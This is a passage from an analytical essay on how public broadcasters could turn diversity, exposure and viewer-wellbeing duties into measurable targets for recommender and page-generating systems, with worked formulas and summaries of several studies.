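Public broadcasters receive public money to fulfil a remit, so it is reasonable to expect their software to serve it too. The case is harder to make for private companies, but Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025) make it for very large online platforms in *A Right to Constructive Optimization*. They argue that these platforms have power because they control the infrastructure, data and knowledge that recommenders require, and that what the platforms present as personalisation may be optimisation in their own interest. They conclude that people have a legitimate claim, as democratic citizens as well as consumers, to have their interests respected when platforms optimise.

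A right of this kind would go further than the option to switch off profiling, which lets people avoid one kind of recommender but gives them no say in what the alternative optimises. However, the argument depends on the size and power of the platforms, so it does not automatically apply to a subscription service with a closed or curated catalogue. It also needs a standard for judging whether optimisation is constructive. *Toward Constructive Optimisation* (2024), a book chapter on the same idea, treats the choice of that standard as one of the first questions for regulation.

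One objection to these obligations is that they could limit editorial freedom. Choosing what goes at the top of a page is an editorial decision, whether a person or a model makes it. A government that can prescribe what a recommender optimizes for can influence what millions of people see, and with a page generator that influence could extend to every position on the screen. A future government might use this power to promote a worse idea of the common good than the present one's.

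In Germany, the legislature sets broad aims and leaves the details to the broadcasters. Rhein, Dreyer and Schulz (2021), in *Rechtliche Vorgaben für die Gestaltung von Software öffentlich-rechtlicher Medienplattformen*, point out that the law does not define "public value" and that the broadcasters specify their own remit through set procedures. This limits the state's influence, but it also lets the broadcasters largely decide what their own duties require. RTBF's contract offers a possible compromise, in which the government requires figures and an annual report but sets no target for the figures. Outsiders can then see what the algorithm promotes, and editors remain free to defend it.

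Another objection is that it is paternalistic for a broadcaster to push documentaries to a viewer who wants comedy. The usual reply is that an engagement-driven page does not give viewers their unfiltered wishes either, because a model only estimates those wishes from behaviour. This reply shows that engagement is not a neutral default, but it does not show that the broadcaster knows better.

RTBF's contract addresses the objection by forbidding the algorithm to divert people from what interests them, and ZDF's reliance on viewers' ratings can also be read as a concession to it. The objection is stronger against some designs than others. One documentary row on a page of ten takes little away from a comedy fan, who can skip it. Hiding comedies to improve someone's taste is much harder to defend, even if the viewer can still find them by searching.

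Technology companies have objected on commercial grounds. Before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, Project DISCO's *How The Digital Services Act Could Change What Europeans See Online* argued that limits on product design would harm innovation and make services worse for users, who could already refuse to have their data processed. A duty that dictates a particular design does cause such harm. The harm is smaller if the law sets an aim and lets engineers find the least harmful way to reach it. ARD's live test, in which one method did best on both engagement and public value, suggests that there can sometimes be no harm at all. That test concerned conventional recommenders, so results for generated pages might differ.

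The factual case for these duties is weaker than some of their supporters assume. Börnchen and colleagues note that some popular beliefs about recommenders, especially about echo chambers, do not hold up in empirical tests. This weakens the case for any duty based only on the fear of echo chambers. The duty to show the breadth of the remit still applies, because a broadcaster owes people a varied offering whether or not a narrow one would polarise them.

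Börnchen and colleagues regard all such compromises as political decisions between competing interests. If they are right, an engineer who decides how many clicks a documentary is worth is making policy, and the broadcaster's supervisory board should know what number the engineer chose.

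## Turning diversity and exposure duties into numbers

Before a supervisory board can discuss a number for diversity, somebody has to decide what to count, which is surprisingly hard. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people working on recommenders at a public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library in the Netherlands. They gave each interviewee fifteen items from the organisation's field and asked for a diverse selection of five, deliberately without defining "diverse".

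Nearly all the interviewees tried to vary topics and genres, but their other approaches differed. Many chose items that differed from each other. Some looked for variety within a single item, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. Others thought about the person receiving the selection, who might want to recognise themselves in it or might need something outside their habits. Others compared the selection with Dutch society, either to reflect it or to give more space to people who are usually left out.

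One interviewee at the broadcaster said that in personalisation, diversity meant "we don't want people to all get the same thing recommended", while pluralism meant covering one topic from several perspectives. Colleagues tended to mix the two up, the interviewee said. A page generator could easily achieve diversity without pluralism by giving every viewer a different topic, each from a single point of view.

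Interviewees often said that a selection should be "diverse enough", which requires a threshold as well as a definition. A broadcaster could take the threshold from an outside source, such as the sizes of the parties in parliament or national population statistics, but choosing the source is also a judgement about what matters. The study shows that three public organisations in one small country could not share a definition. It can't show which meanings matter most, because the researchers picked the fifteen items, and eleven of the twelve interviewees were white and nine were men.

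The Dutch broadcaster already asked users every day to rate programmes they had recently watched, for example on whether several perspectives or certain population groups appeared, and combined the answers into a "public value score". Unlike most of the survey scores in the ZDF-Compass, this score is for an individual programme, so a recommender can use it. However, it doesn't measure how the programmes on a page fit together.

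### Four models of democracy

Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam argued in 2019 that the right kind of diversity depends on what one thinks the media should do in a democracy. She described four models:

- In the **liberal** model, people know best what they need. The recommender follows their interests and helps them to specialise.
- In the **participatory** model, citizens need to know enough to play an active part in society. Everyone hears about the important topics, at a level they can follow, and viewpoints appear roughly in proportion to their support.
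- In the **deliberative** model, people should weigh competing arguments. Viewpoints get equal space and a neutral tone.
- In the **critical** model, the media should challenge existing power. Marginalised voices get extra space, and the tone can be angry or emotional.

A liberal page shows the ten farming programmes from earlier to viewers who like farming. A participatory page shows some of them to everyone when farming policy is in the news. A deliberative page gives farmers, consumers and conservationists equal space. If the catalogue has a film about seasonal farm workers whom none of the ten programmes interviewed, a critical page might lead with it.

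*Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) translates the models into expected measurements. A dash means the model sets no particular expectation.

| What to measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the topics a person usually reads | Low | High | – | – |
| Distance from the difficulty a person is used to | Low | Low | – | – |
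| Difference between what different people get | High | Low | Low | – |
| Emotional tone | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Balance of viewpoints | – | As in society | Equal | Reverse of the usual balance |
| Shift in the share of minority voices | – | Medium | – | High |

The first and third rows contain direct contradictions. A recommender that gives each person more of their usual topics, and gives different people different things, scores well under the liberal model and badly under the participatory one. A recommender therefore cannot simply maximise diversity.

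The legal duties don't correspond exactly to the models either. The German aim of open opinion formation and broad discourse seems closest to the deliberative model. RTBF's contract mixes the participatory and liberal models, since it gives priority to news and culture but forbids using the algorithm to divert people from what interests them. The models also concern news, and it's unclear what an equal balance of viewpoints would mean for a row of sitcoms. A broadcaster could apply one model to part of the page, as in Vrijenhoek's example of a news site that applies the critical model to a small section called "A different perspective".

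### Distance, coverage, novelty and serendipity

Computer scientists have mostly measured diversity as the average distance between the items in a list. For a list of n items, this is

diversity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j)

where d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j, and the sum runs over every pair. Take the invented page with two sitcoms, a crime series and three documentaries, and let the distance be 0 for two programmes of the same genre and 1 otherwise. Six programmes make fifteen pairs. One pair consists of two sitcoms and three pairs consist of two documentaries, so eleven pairs differ and the page scores 11/15, or 0.73.

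Suppose the page instead contains a sitcom, a quiz, a soap opera, a thriller, a talent show and a romance. Every pair differs, and the measure rewards any kind of difference, so the page scores a perfect 1 without any information, education or advice. The order of the items doesn't affect the score either, so moving all the documentaries to the bottom of a page leaves its score the same.

The choice of distance measure matters as much as the formula. Vrijenhoek's tests on news articles measured distance by comparing the words in each pair. Almost any two articles use different words, so four neural recommenders all scored between 0.98 and 0.99, and the scores were little help in choosing between them. Vrijenhoek and colleagues cite a user study in which average distance could stand in for people's sense of variety, but only when it used the right details for the domain.

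In *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022), a conference talk, the broadcaster ZDF acknowledged that values are not easy to measure directly, so it has to translate them into "public value metrics". Grün lists four that ZDF uses together: diversity, coverage, novelty and serendipity.

Coverage is the share of the recommendable catalogue that the service recommends to at least one user:

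coverage = number of different items recommended to anyone / number of items in the catalogue

Coverage counts every programme recommended at least once, so it can be high even when nearly all recommendations go to a few popular programmes. Suppose 100,000 viewers each receive a page of fifteen programmes from a catalogue of 20,000, which makes 1.5 million recommendations. If 99% of them go to the 400 most popular programmes, the remaining 15,000 can still go to 15,000 different programmes, once each. Coverage is then 77%. It therefore makes sense to report coverage together with popularity bias, as Hauck and colleagues do for ARD. Popularity bias, measured as the share of recommendations that go to the most popular 2% of programmes, is 99% in this example.

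Novelty at ZDF means how often the system recommends niche content, and serendipity means how often it recommends content outside a person's known areas of interest. These are one-line definitions, and a team has to fill in the rest. The simplest formulas would be

novelty = recommended items outside the most-watched 10% / all recommended items

serendipity = recommended items from genres new to this viewer / all recommended items

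The 10% threshold is arbitrary, and so is the decision about when a genre stops being new. Researchers also often define "novelty" as how much an item differs from what the person has seen before, which is close to what ZDF calls "serendipity". They usually call an item serendipitous only if it pleasantly surprises the person. By ZDF's definition, an opera recommended to a football fan counts fully as serendipitous even if it bores them. That definition may be right for a duty to offer variety, but it's a poor basis for saying that viewers discovered something.

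All these measures except coverage depend on descriptions of the programmes or records of viewing. If the catalogue labels a film on Roman roads only as "documentary", no formula will count it as culture. The same labels can also be used to check human editors. *Let Me Entertain You* (de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues, 2025) examines both editorial and algorithmic recommendations at public broadcasters for bias.

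### Measuring distance from a target

A duty usually requires a particular mix, such as some of each part of the remit, and calibration measures how far a list is from one. In its original form, the target is the viewer's own history, so someone who watches 80% comedy should get about 80% comedy. The usual formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(c) · log₂(P(c) / Q(c))

where P(c) is the share of category c in the target and Q(c) its share in the recommendations. The result is 0 when the two mixes are the same. It becomes infinite if a category in the target is missing from the recommendations, so in practice engineers blend a little of each mix into the other.

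A broadcaster could keep the formula but set P to a mix that its management has approved instead of the viewer's history. The mix might be 50% entertainment, 20% information and 10% each for education, culture and advice. This would turn a liberal measure into one that could suit the participatory model.

RADio, a family of measures that Vrijenhoek and colleagues developed, generalises this idea. Its users must choose which feature to measure, what to compare the recommendations with, and whether the difference should be small or large. The comparison can be with the person's history, what other people get, or the whole pool of available items.

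RADio also takes position into account, by giving each item a weight of 1 divided by its rank:

Q(c) = Σ 1/rank over the items in category c, divided by Σ 1/rank over all items

It then computes the distance between P and Q as

distance = √( H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

where H(P) = −Σ P(c) · log₂ P(c) is the entropy of a mix, which is higher the more evenly the mix is spread. This is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common, and unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence it comes out the same whichever mix goes first.

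Suppose the target is 25% documentaries, and a list has one documentary and three comedies. The four positions, from first to last, have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. In last place, the documentary makes up 12% of the weighted list, and the distance from the target is 0.14. In second place it makes up 24%, and the distance is about 0.01. In first place it makes up 48%, and the distance rises to 0.20.

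The list led by the documentary therefore gets the worst score of the three. This is correct when the aim is to match a target exactly, but many public-interest duties are minimums. A broadcaster that must show at least 25% documentaries should measure only the shortfall.

Ignoring direction causes a more serious problem for the critical model, where the goal is a large difference from the usual share of minority voices. If people from minorities make up 10% of those who appear in the catalogue, a list in which they make up 20% is at a distance of 0.12 from it, while a list with none of them is at a distance of 0.23. A team that simply sought the largest difference would choose the list that excludes them.

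An earlier version of the measure, also in Vrijenhoek's dissertation, avoids this by using a ratio:

ratio = (minority voices recommended / minority voices available) ÷ (majority voices recommended / majority voices available)

The list with 20% now scores 2.25, and the list with none scores 0. A directional measure is safer for any duty that favours a particular group.

Vrijenhoek tested RADio on a Microsoft dataset of people reading news on MSN in autumn 2019, comparing the four neural recommenders with a random selection and a list of the most popular articles. On the balance of political voices, the neural recommenders differed from the available articles by 0.12 to 0.14, and the random selection differed by 0.26. The random selection best met the critical model's expectations, but Vrijenhoek rightly doesn't treat this as a reason to recommend articles at random.

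The labels behind some of these results were crude. The software counted someone as a minority voice if it recognised them as a person but could not match them to a Wikipedia page. That rule would include a white dentist who has no page and exclude a famous politician from an ethnic minority. The software measured emotional tone with a standard word-based sentiment score. Vrijenhoek had no correct labels to check the software against and calls it an imperfect approximation. The formulas may well be sound, but the data on viewpoints and minorities are not yet good enough to show whether a service meets a duty.

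Two further limits apply even with perfect labels. The formulas treat all categories as equally different from one another, so swapping a news bulletin for a current-affairs programme counts as much as swapping it for a quiz. A comparison with the catalogue also can't reveal gaps in the catalogue itself. If a broadcaster has commissioned nothing about farm workers, its recommender can match the catalogue perfectly without ever showing them.

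### Commonality

Most diversity measures average a score across users, so a varied page for one person makes up for a narrow one for another. This is a problem for public broadcasters, which are supposed to reach everyone and give people something in common. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of whether the whole population becomes familiar with a category of works chosen by human editors, such as films by female directors.

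The calculation starts with one viewer scanning a ranked list from the top. After each item, the viewer continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, so

P(stop after item k) = (1 − γ) · γᵏ⁻¹

The viewer's familiarity with the category is the share of its works that they can expect to have passed by the time they stop:

familiarity = Σ P(stop after item k) · (works from the category among the first k items / all works in the category)

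Commonality is then the product over all viewers:

commonality = familiarity of viewer 1 × familiarity of viewer 2 × … × familiarity of the last viewer

Multiplying viewers' familiarity scores, rather than averaging them, prevents a service from making up for neglecting one viewer by doing more for another. If two viewers each have a familiarity of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the product falls to 0.09.

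A single viewer with a familiarity of zero makes the whole product zero, so a broadcaster measuring familiarity with films for adults, for example, would first have to leave out children's profiles. With a million viewers, the product is also far too small to interpret. Ferraro and colleagues rank systems by its logarithm and, when there are several categories, add up each system's ranks. The result shows which system is best but not whether any of them is good enough. To set a fixed target, a broadcaster could take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of viewers, which gives 0.5 and 0.3 in the two cases above.

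A high score also doesn't guarantee that people have encountered the same works. Suppose a category has ten films, and one viewer is shown five of them while another is shown the other five in the same positions. Their familiarity scores are the same as if both had been shown the same five. To ensure shared works, editors need to keep the category very short. If it contains a single landmark documentary, people can become familiar with the category only through that film. Short categories are also more practical, because with 2,000 documentaries in the category and fifteen places on the page, familiarity can never exceed 0.75%.

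Ferraro and colleagues compared commonality with other measures on public data about films, music and books, using categories such as female creators and non-Western works. They scored how similarly the measures ranked a set of recommenders, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. Commonality agreed fairly well with average distance between items, scoring 0.73 for films, 0.85 for music and 0.78 for books. It had little consistent relation to a standard measure of accuracy, scoring −0.21, 0.45 and 0.07. Removing some of the category labels changed the ranking of recommenders only slightly, which is useful for a broadcaster with incomplete records.

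RADio's fragmentation measure captures how much recommendations differ between people, so it falls to zero if everybody gets the same six quiz shows. Commonality differs from this because it requires the shared experience to include works that editors consider important. Both measures were tested on ranked lists, so the tests don't show how either behaves on pages with rows.

### One row in four

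If one of a page's four rows contains public-interest programmes, the page meets a 25% quota by row count wherever that row appears. But if everyone sees the top row and half the viewers who reach each row go on to the next, the share of viewers reaching each row gives attention weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 from top to bottom, which add up to 1.875.

The exposure of a row, as a share of the page, is

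exposure = weight of the row / sum of all the weights

A public-interest row in fourth place receives 0.125/1.875, or 6.7%, of the attention. In second place it receives 0.5/1.875, or 26.7%. Both pages count the same under the quota, though the second gives the programmes four times as much attention. Adding another public-interest row may not compensate for low placement. If such rows fill third and fourth place, they are half the page by count but receive 20% of the attention.

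These weights are an assumption, and the result depends on them. Two other sets of weights are common in research on ranking: 1 divided by the rank, as in RADio, and 1 divided by log₂(rank + 1), which falls more gently. For the four-row page they give these shares:

| Position of the row | Weight halves with each row | 1/rank | 1/log₂(rank + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 53.3% | 48.0% | 39.0% |
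| Row 2 | 26.7% | 24.0% | 24.6% |
| Row 3 | 13.3% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| Row 4 | 6.7% | 12.0% | 16.8% |

With a target of 25% of attention, the page with the public-interest row in second place passes under the first set of weights and fails under the other two. A service that could choose its weights after seeing the results could choose ones that make it pass. The service should therefore fix its weights in advance and publish them with the target.

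A row is also only a convenient unit, because the duties concern programmes and their makers. For a single programme, the weight needs a row and a column, and the simplest version multiplies the two:

attention(row r, column c) = weight of row r × weight of column c

A regional producer's exposure is then the sum of these values over every place its programmes appear, across all pages, divided by the sum over every place on those pages. This counts a documentary placed third in a general row called "New this week" but adds little for one in the twelfth column, which most viewers would have to scroll sideways to see.

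### Estimating attention on a real page

The eye-tracking study by Kang and colleagues suggests that attention declines much more gently down the page than in the invented example. If the share of screens on which viewers looked at a row's first film fell steadily from 91% for the top row to 57% for the sixth, each row would receive about 9% less attention than the one above. The public-interest row in fourth place would then get 21.6% of the attention, instead of the 6.7% in the invented example.

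I hesitate to apply that figure to a television homepage. People choosing from unfamiliar mock pages have good reason to look around, whereas someone at home can resume last night's series in seconds. A single look is also a very low threshold for attention. But the comparison shows that borrowing weights from the literature can change measured exposure threefold.

A service can get better estimates from its own pages. The easiest source is a log of which rows appeared on the screen. If a generator adds rows only as the viewer scrolls, as GenPage often does, rows it never generated had no exposure. The log gives an upper limit on exposure, since people can scroll past a row without looking at it. Phones and televisions need separate weights because their screens differ.

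Clicks offer more information, but popular rows usually appear near the top, so ordinary click records make it hard to tell whether people click a row because of its position or because they like it. Random swaps can separate the two effects. For a small share of viewers, the service swaps the second and fourth rows and compares how often people click the same documentary row in each place. If they click it on 3% of pages in second place and 1.2% in fourth, then fourth place is worth 0.4 times as much as second.

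That click ratio probably exaggerates the loss of attention in lower rows, because people in the eye-tracking data seemed less likely to click a film there even after looking at it. Swapping rows on a generated page also disrupts the order the model composed them in, so it changes more than the row's position. Swapping neighbouring rows and combining the ratios would be cleaner, because it disrupts each page less.

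### When a row stops people scrolling

Weights that work well on average can still be wrong for a particular page. Ferraro and colleagues use a formula that gives every item the same chance of ending a viewer's browsing, regardless of its relevance. But Netflix's notion of stopping power implies that some rows end browsing much more often than others.

To include this, the weight of each row can depend on the rows above it:

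weight of row r = (1 − s₁) · (1 − s₂) · … · (1 − sᵣ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the probability that a viewer stops at the first row, s₂ the probability that a viewer who reaches the second row stops there, and so on. If every s is 0.5, the result is the original set of weights. If the top row is Continue Watching and 80% of viewers stop there, the weights become 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and a public-interest row in second place receives 14.8% of the attention instead of 26.7%. If only 20% stop at the top row, the public-interest row receives 33.3%.

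The second row can therefore meet or miss a 25% target depending on what is above it. If a team trains a generator to meet the target using fixed weights, and otherwise rewards engagement, the generator may learn to put documentaries directly beneath the rows where most people stop. It would then meet the target even though few people saw the documentaries. Estimating the weights separately for each page would close much of the gap between measured and actual exposure, but the estimates would depend on a model of viewers that someone also has to check.

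A viewer who resumes a series and never reaches the documentaries has found what they came for and may browse tomorrow, so the page has not necessarily failed them. Whether one such evening should count against the broadcaster depends on its measurement period.

### Per page, per user and across all users

A broadcaster can apply a target of 25% of attention to every page, to each user's pages over a month, or to all users' pages together. The four-row page, with the original weights, shows how far these can come apart:

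| Where the public-interest row appears | Every page | Each user over a month | All users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second on every page | Met | Met | Met |
| First on every other page, otherwise absent | Fails on half the pages | Met, at 26.7% | Met, at 26.7% |
| First for half the users, never for the rest | Fails on half the pages | Fails for half the users | Met, at 26.7% |

The total is the same in all three cases if everyone opens the same number of pages. But in the last case, half the public never gets a public-interest row, and a report that gave only the total would not show this. A personalised system could easily produce this result, because it can send documentaries to the people who already watch them.

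The assumption about how many pages each user opens also matters. Consider a service with 100 heavy users who each open 30 pages a month and 900 light users who each open two. If public-interest rows get 40% of attention on the heavy users' pages and 5% on the light users' pages, the average over all 4,800 pages is 26.9%, which meets the target, but the average over the 1,000 people is 8.5%. The average over people is clearly the relevant figure for a duty to serve all audiences.

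If every page meets a target for minimum share of attention, the averages meet it too. This does not hold for duties about range. A service could give 26.7% of every page to public-interest programmes but show each viewer the same three films about Rome all month. Every page would meet the share target, but the service would fail a requirement to offer each user all five parts of the remit within the month. A viewer could also be offered the full range over several days, with news on Monday, culture on Tuesday and advice on Wednesday, for example, without any page containing all of it.

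A service can offer every user a full range of programmes and still fail to give programme makers wide exposure. If it draws everyone's range from the same 100 programmes, it covers 0.5% of a 20,000-programme catalogue. Conversely, if it gives each viewer a different narrow niche, it can cover most of the catalogue while nobody sees much variety. Commonality and coverage also compete for places on the page, because a place used to show everyone a landmark documentary can't go to a rarely seen programme.

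In Vrijenhoek's data, measuring over time made targets easier to reach. When the calculation included the top five items from a person's earlier recommendations, with recent ones weighted more heavily, the average distance from the person's usual topics fell by 0.06 for the neural recommenders, from around 0.6. Part of the drop occurs because a longer list has more room for small categories, and the distance for random recommendations also fell, by 0.03. The figures come from the six days of data used to train the systems, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting the results of a live service.

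A strict target for every page has its own drawbacks. Vrijenhoek points out that if every recommendation follows the same mix, the result may become monotonous, and a system told to reflect the balance of politics might put the largest party first every time. A minimum for each user over a month lets the generator skip the documentaries on an evening when someone only wants to finish a series. Software can also check how many people fell below the minimum and by how much, which an overall average doesn't show. Exposure for producers makes sense mainly when measured across all users, because a regional film-maker needs an audience somewhere but doesn't need a place on every page.

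## Choosing signals of wellbeing

Software can count the documentaries on a page before anyone opens it. Wellbeing is harder to encode because it is a state of the viewer, and the same page can suit one person and keep another up too late. It also changes slowly and for many reasons. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026), a six-month trial of alternative social media feeds, measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a survey that asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested and found their days interesting. A homepage could affect any of these answers, but so could a new baby or problems at work.

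A service therefore needs a signal that it can observe sooner, and some reason to believe that the signal tracks wellbeing.

### Six episodes in one night

Suppose the viewer from the earlier examples starts a thriller at nine in the evening and finishes the sixth episode at three. GenPage's training treats this as a success. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series binged in one night earns a higher reward than ten minutes of a film because they take it to reflect stronger satisfaction. The binge is reasonable evidence that the viewer liked the thriller, since few people sit through six episodes of something they dislike. But the viewing log doesn't record whether the viewer was on holiday or had an exam at eight that morning.

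*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft et al., 2026), another Netflix paper, seems to view bingeing less favourably. It describes a language model that takes a viewer's history as text and ranks the whole catalogue in one pass, without composing a page. It warns that a model trained on raw viewing records might "over-recommend binge-watching over discovery". To counter this, the training gives some kinds of viewing more weight than others.

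Their stated reasons have little to do with wellbeing. They want a suitable mix of films, series, games, live events and podcasts, and they want long-term satisfaction. They estimate satisfaction from whether a kind of viewing tends to bring people back, lead them to explore more of the catalogue or keep them using the service. This estimate doesn't account for sleep or regret, so a binge that brings the viewer back the next evening could still score well.

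The two papers are therefore compatible. A service can value six episodes of a series above ten minutes of a film and still value the first episode of an unfamiliar series above the seventh episode of the familiar one. Neither preference protects the viewer's sleep. If the recommender were trained only to promote discovery, the viewer might stay up just as late watching the first episodes of six different series.

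GenRec's live test doesn't show whether the reweighting helps people. It ran for four weeks on about 10% of Netflix's traffic and raised the company's core metric by 0.006%, a change statistically detectable only on a very large service. Li and colleagues don't report whether bingeing fell or how viewers felt. They rely on indirect measures because true long-term ones are "noisy and delayed". A public broadcaster would face the same difficulty with far fewer viewers.

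### Six possible signals

The main candidates differ in what they measure and in how a service, deliberately or not, could improve the number without helping anyone.

| Signal | What it measures | How much data it gives | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated satisfaction | A viewer's opinion of one programme | Very little, because few people answer | The service asks when people are enjoying themselves |
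| Regret survey | Whether viewers wish they had spent the time differently | Very little, and only after the session | The service skips the sessions people are likeliest to regret |
| Retention | Whether viewers come back | A lot, but late | Habit and cliffhangers also bring people back |
| Explicit controls | What viewers refuse or ask for | Little, because few people use them | The service hides the button, then reports few complaints |
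| Ratings of content | A quality of the programme | A rating for every programme, even a new one | The rating rewards a superficial feature |
| Time limits | Whether viewing exceeds what the viewer planned | Data only on people who set a limit | People dismiss the reminder or switch to another device |

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has trained a recommender on users' stated satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question below the video: "Are you satisfied with this video?" The app shows it on about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of the questions they see, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. At that rate, a broadcaster whose viewers start 100,000 programmes an evening would collect fewer than ten answers a night. It would need more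 than five years to average one answer per programme across a catalogue of 20,000.

The answers were still useful. Kuaishou's engineers trained a separate part of the ranking model on them, so that the much larger amount of behavioural data would not outweigh them. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. Training on what people say they like can therefore raise engagement.

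The satisfaction question can appear after as little as seven seconds, while the video is still playing, so it measures enjoyment in the moment. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou found that "satisfied" answers were associated with above-average engagement, and took this as a sign that the question works. The association also suggests that the answers miss some of the same problems that engagement does, since someone watching a fifth episode at two in the morning would probably tap "satisfied".

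Longer surveys can ask about more than people's immediate experience, but people tend to ignore them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a platform for research on news recommendation. Its designers tried to keep their weekly surveys short but still got a very low response rate.

In a regret survey, people rate a session after it ends. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret* (2024) compared participants' ratings of how much they regretted a phone session, on a seven-point scale, with 34,000 screenshots of what was on the screen. Regret differed by activity. One participant almost never regretted contact with people they knew, and another felt slightly less regret about content they had searched for than about "the random stuff". *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), summarising the same line of research, reports that people depart from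 what they meant to do in about 60% of sessions, and that regret is highest when they do, including when recommendations distract them.

If this holds for television, whether viewing fits the viewer's plans matters more than how many hours it takes. One unplanned episode before an early start may cause more regret than six on a free evening. The timing of the question also matters, because *Before You Scroll Again* notes that regret about things people did is stronger in the short term, while regret about things they failed to do builds up over the long run. Asking viewers the next morning could detect regret about a late night, but would probably miss regret about a year of watching only thrillers.

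The word "regret" can cause confusion between a broadcaster and its engineers. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that in recommender research it often means what a system loses by exploring its options inefficiently. An engineer told to minimise regret could therefore build a system that learns people's habits faster.

Retention is appealing largely because measuring it requires no survey. It also matters commercially. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which describes work at the image-sharing service Pinterest, calls retention critical because sustained use typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. But *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) warns that people may also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. Retention can even fall when wellbeing improves, such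 as when a viewer decides to watch less television and sleep more.

Ratings of content are not limited by how few viewers answer questions, because editors or software can rate a programme before anyone has watched it. But a rating may measure something other than its name suggests. Stray and colleagues planned to promote posts that a classifier scored as nuanced, but dropped the classifier after finding that its scores depended mostly on length. They also dropped a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts. Even an accurate rating of a programme doesn't measure how it affects a particular viewer.

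Reminders meant to protect sleep can backfire if the recommender learns from them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a major short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, users randomly chosen to be eligible for the boost used the platform 14.75% more late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

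Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, and that it showed them more once the reminders revealed this. A plain message outside the recommended content would give the recommender less to learn from. On a page generated by a model like GenPage, which Netflix updates daily, a reminder in the form of a programme could start to change recommendations within a day or so.

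### Engagement and stated preference

In theory, ranking by what people say they want should avoid many of the problems of ranking by behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed the posts in random order and recorded how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

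Overall, people valued the engagement-ranked posts slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a unit that compares an effect with the usual spread of answers). They valued the political posts among them less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter had found in internal tests that its ranking made people spend more time on the service, so at least for politics, a ranking that increased time spent also selected posts that people said they valued less.

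Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each post 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest. This feed contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement-based one. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the opposing party. The share of posts hostile to that party stayed about the same.

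Building pages on stated preference has a serious drawback for a public broadcaster. It could improve viewers' moods by leaving out views they dislike, which would undermine the broadcaster's duty to support broad discourse.

With only three possible scores, many posts tie, and the first version of the method chose among them at random. When the researchers instead favoured the tied posts that were less hostile to the opposing party, the feed contained much less of this hostility and did not show people more posts from their own side. A broadcaster could similarly use a public-interest rule to choose between programmes that a viewer wants equally. However, the Twitter result comes only from a simulation with about twenty posts to choose from per person, and nobody used the resulting feed.

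### Trials that changed the feed

Two later trials did change what people saw. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. After three days of ordinary use, the extension spent a week moving hostile political posts down some participants' feeds and moving more of them up in others', with a separate control group for each. A language model identified the posts, which had to express at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to bipartisanship.

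In the paper's first version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), about three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience. This makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned each person to the ordinary feeds or to one of five new rankings. Two promoted constructive posts, and one of those also demoted toxic ones. Two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other with posts that defied political stereotypes. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

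The main effects in the three studies were as follows.

| What the researchers compared | Mood and experience | Attitudes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking with newest posts first (Twitter, 2023) | Anger up 0.27 SD, happiness up 0.12 SD | Feelings about the opposing party worse by 0.17 SD | Not measured |
| Fewer hostile posts with an ordinary feed (X, 2024) | In the feed, anger down 5.1 points and sadness down 3.7 out of 100; no clear change in the later survey | Warmth towards the opposing party up 2.1 points out of 100 | No clear change |
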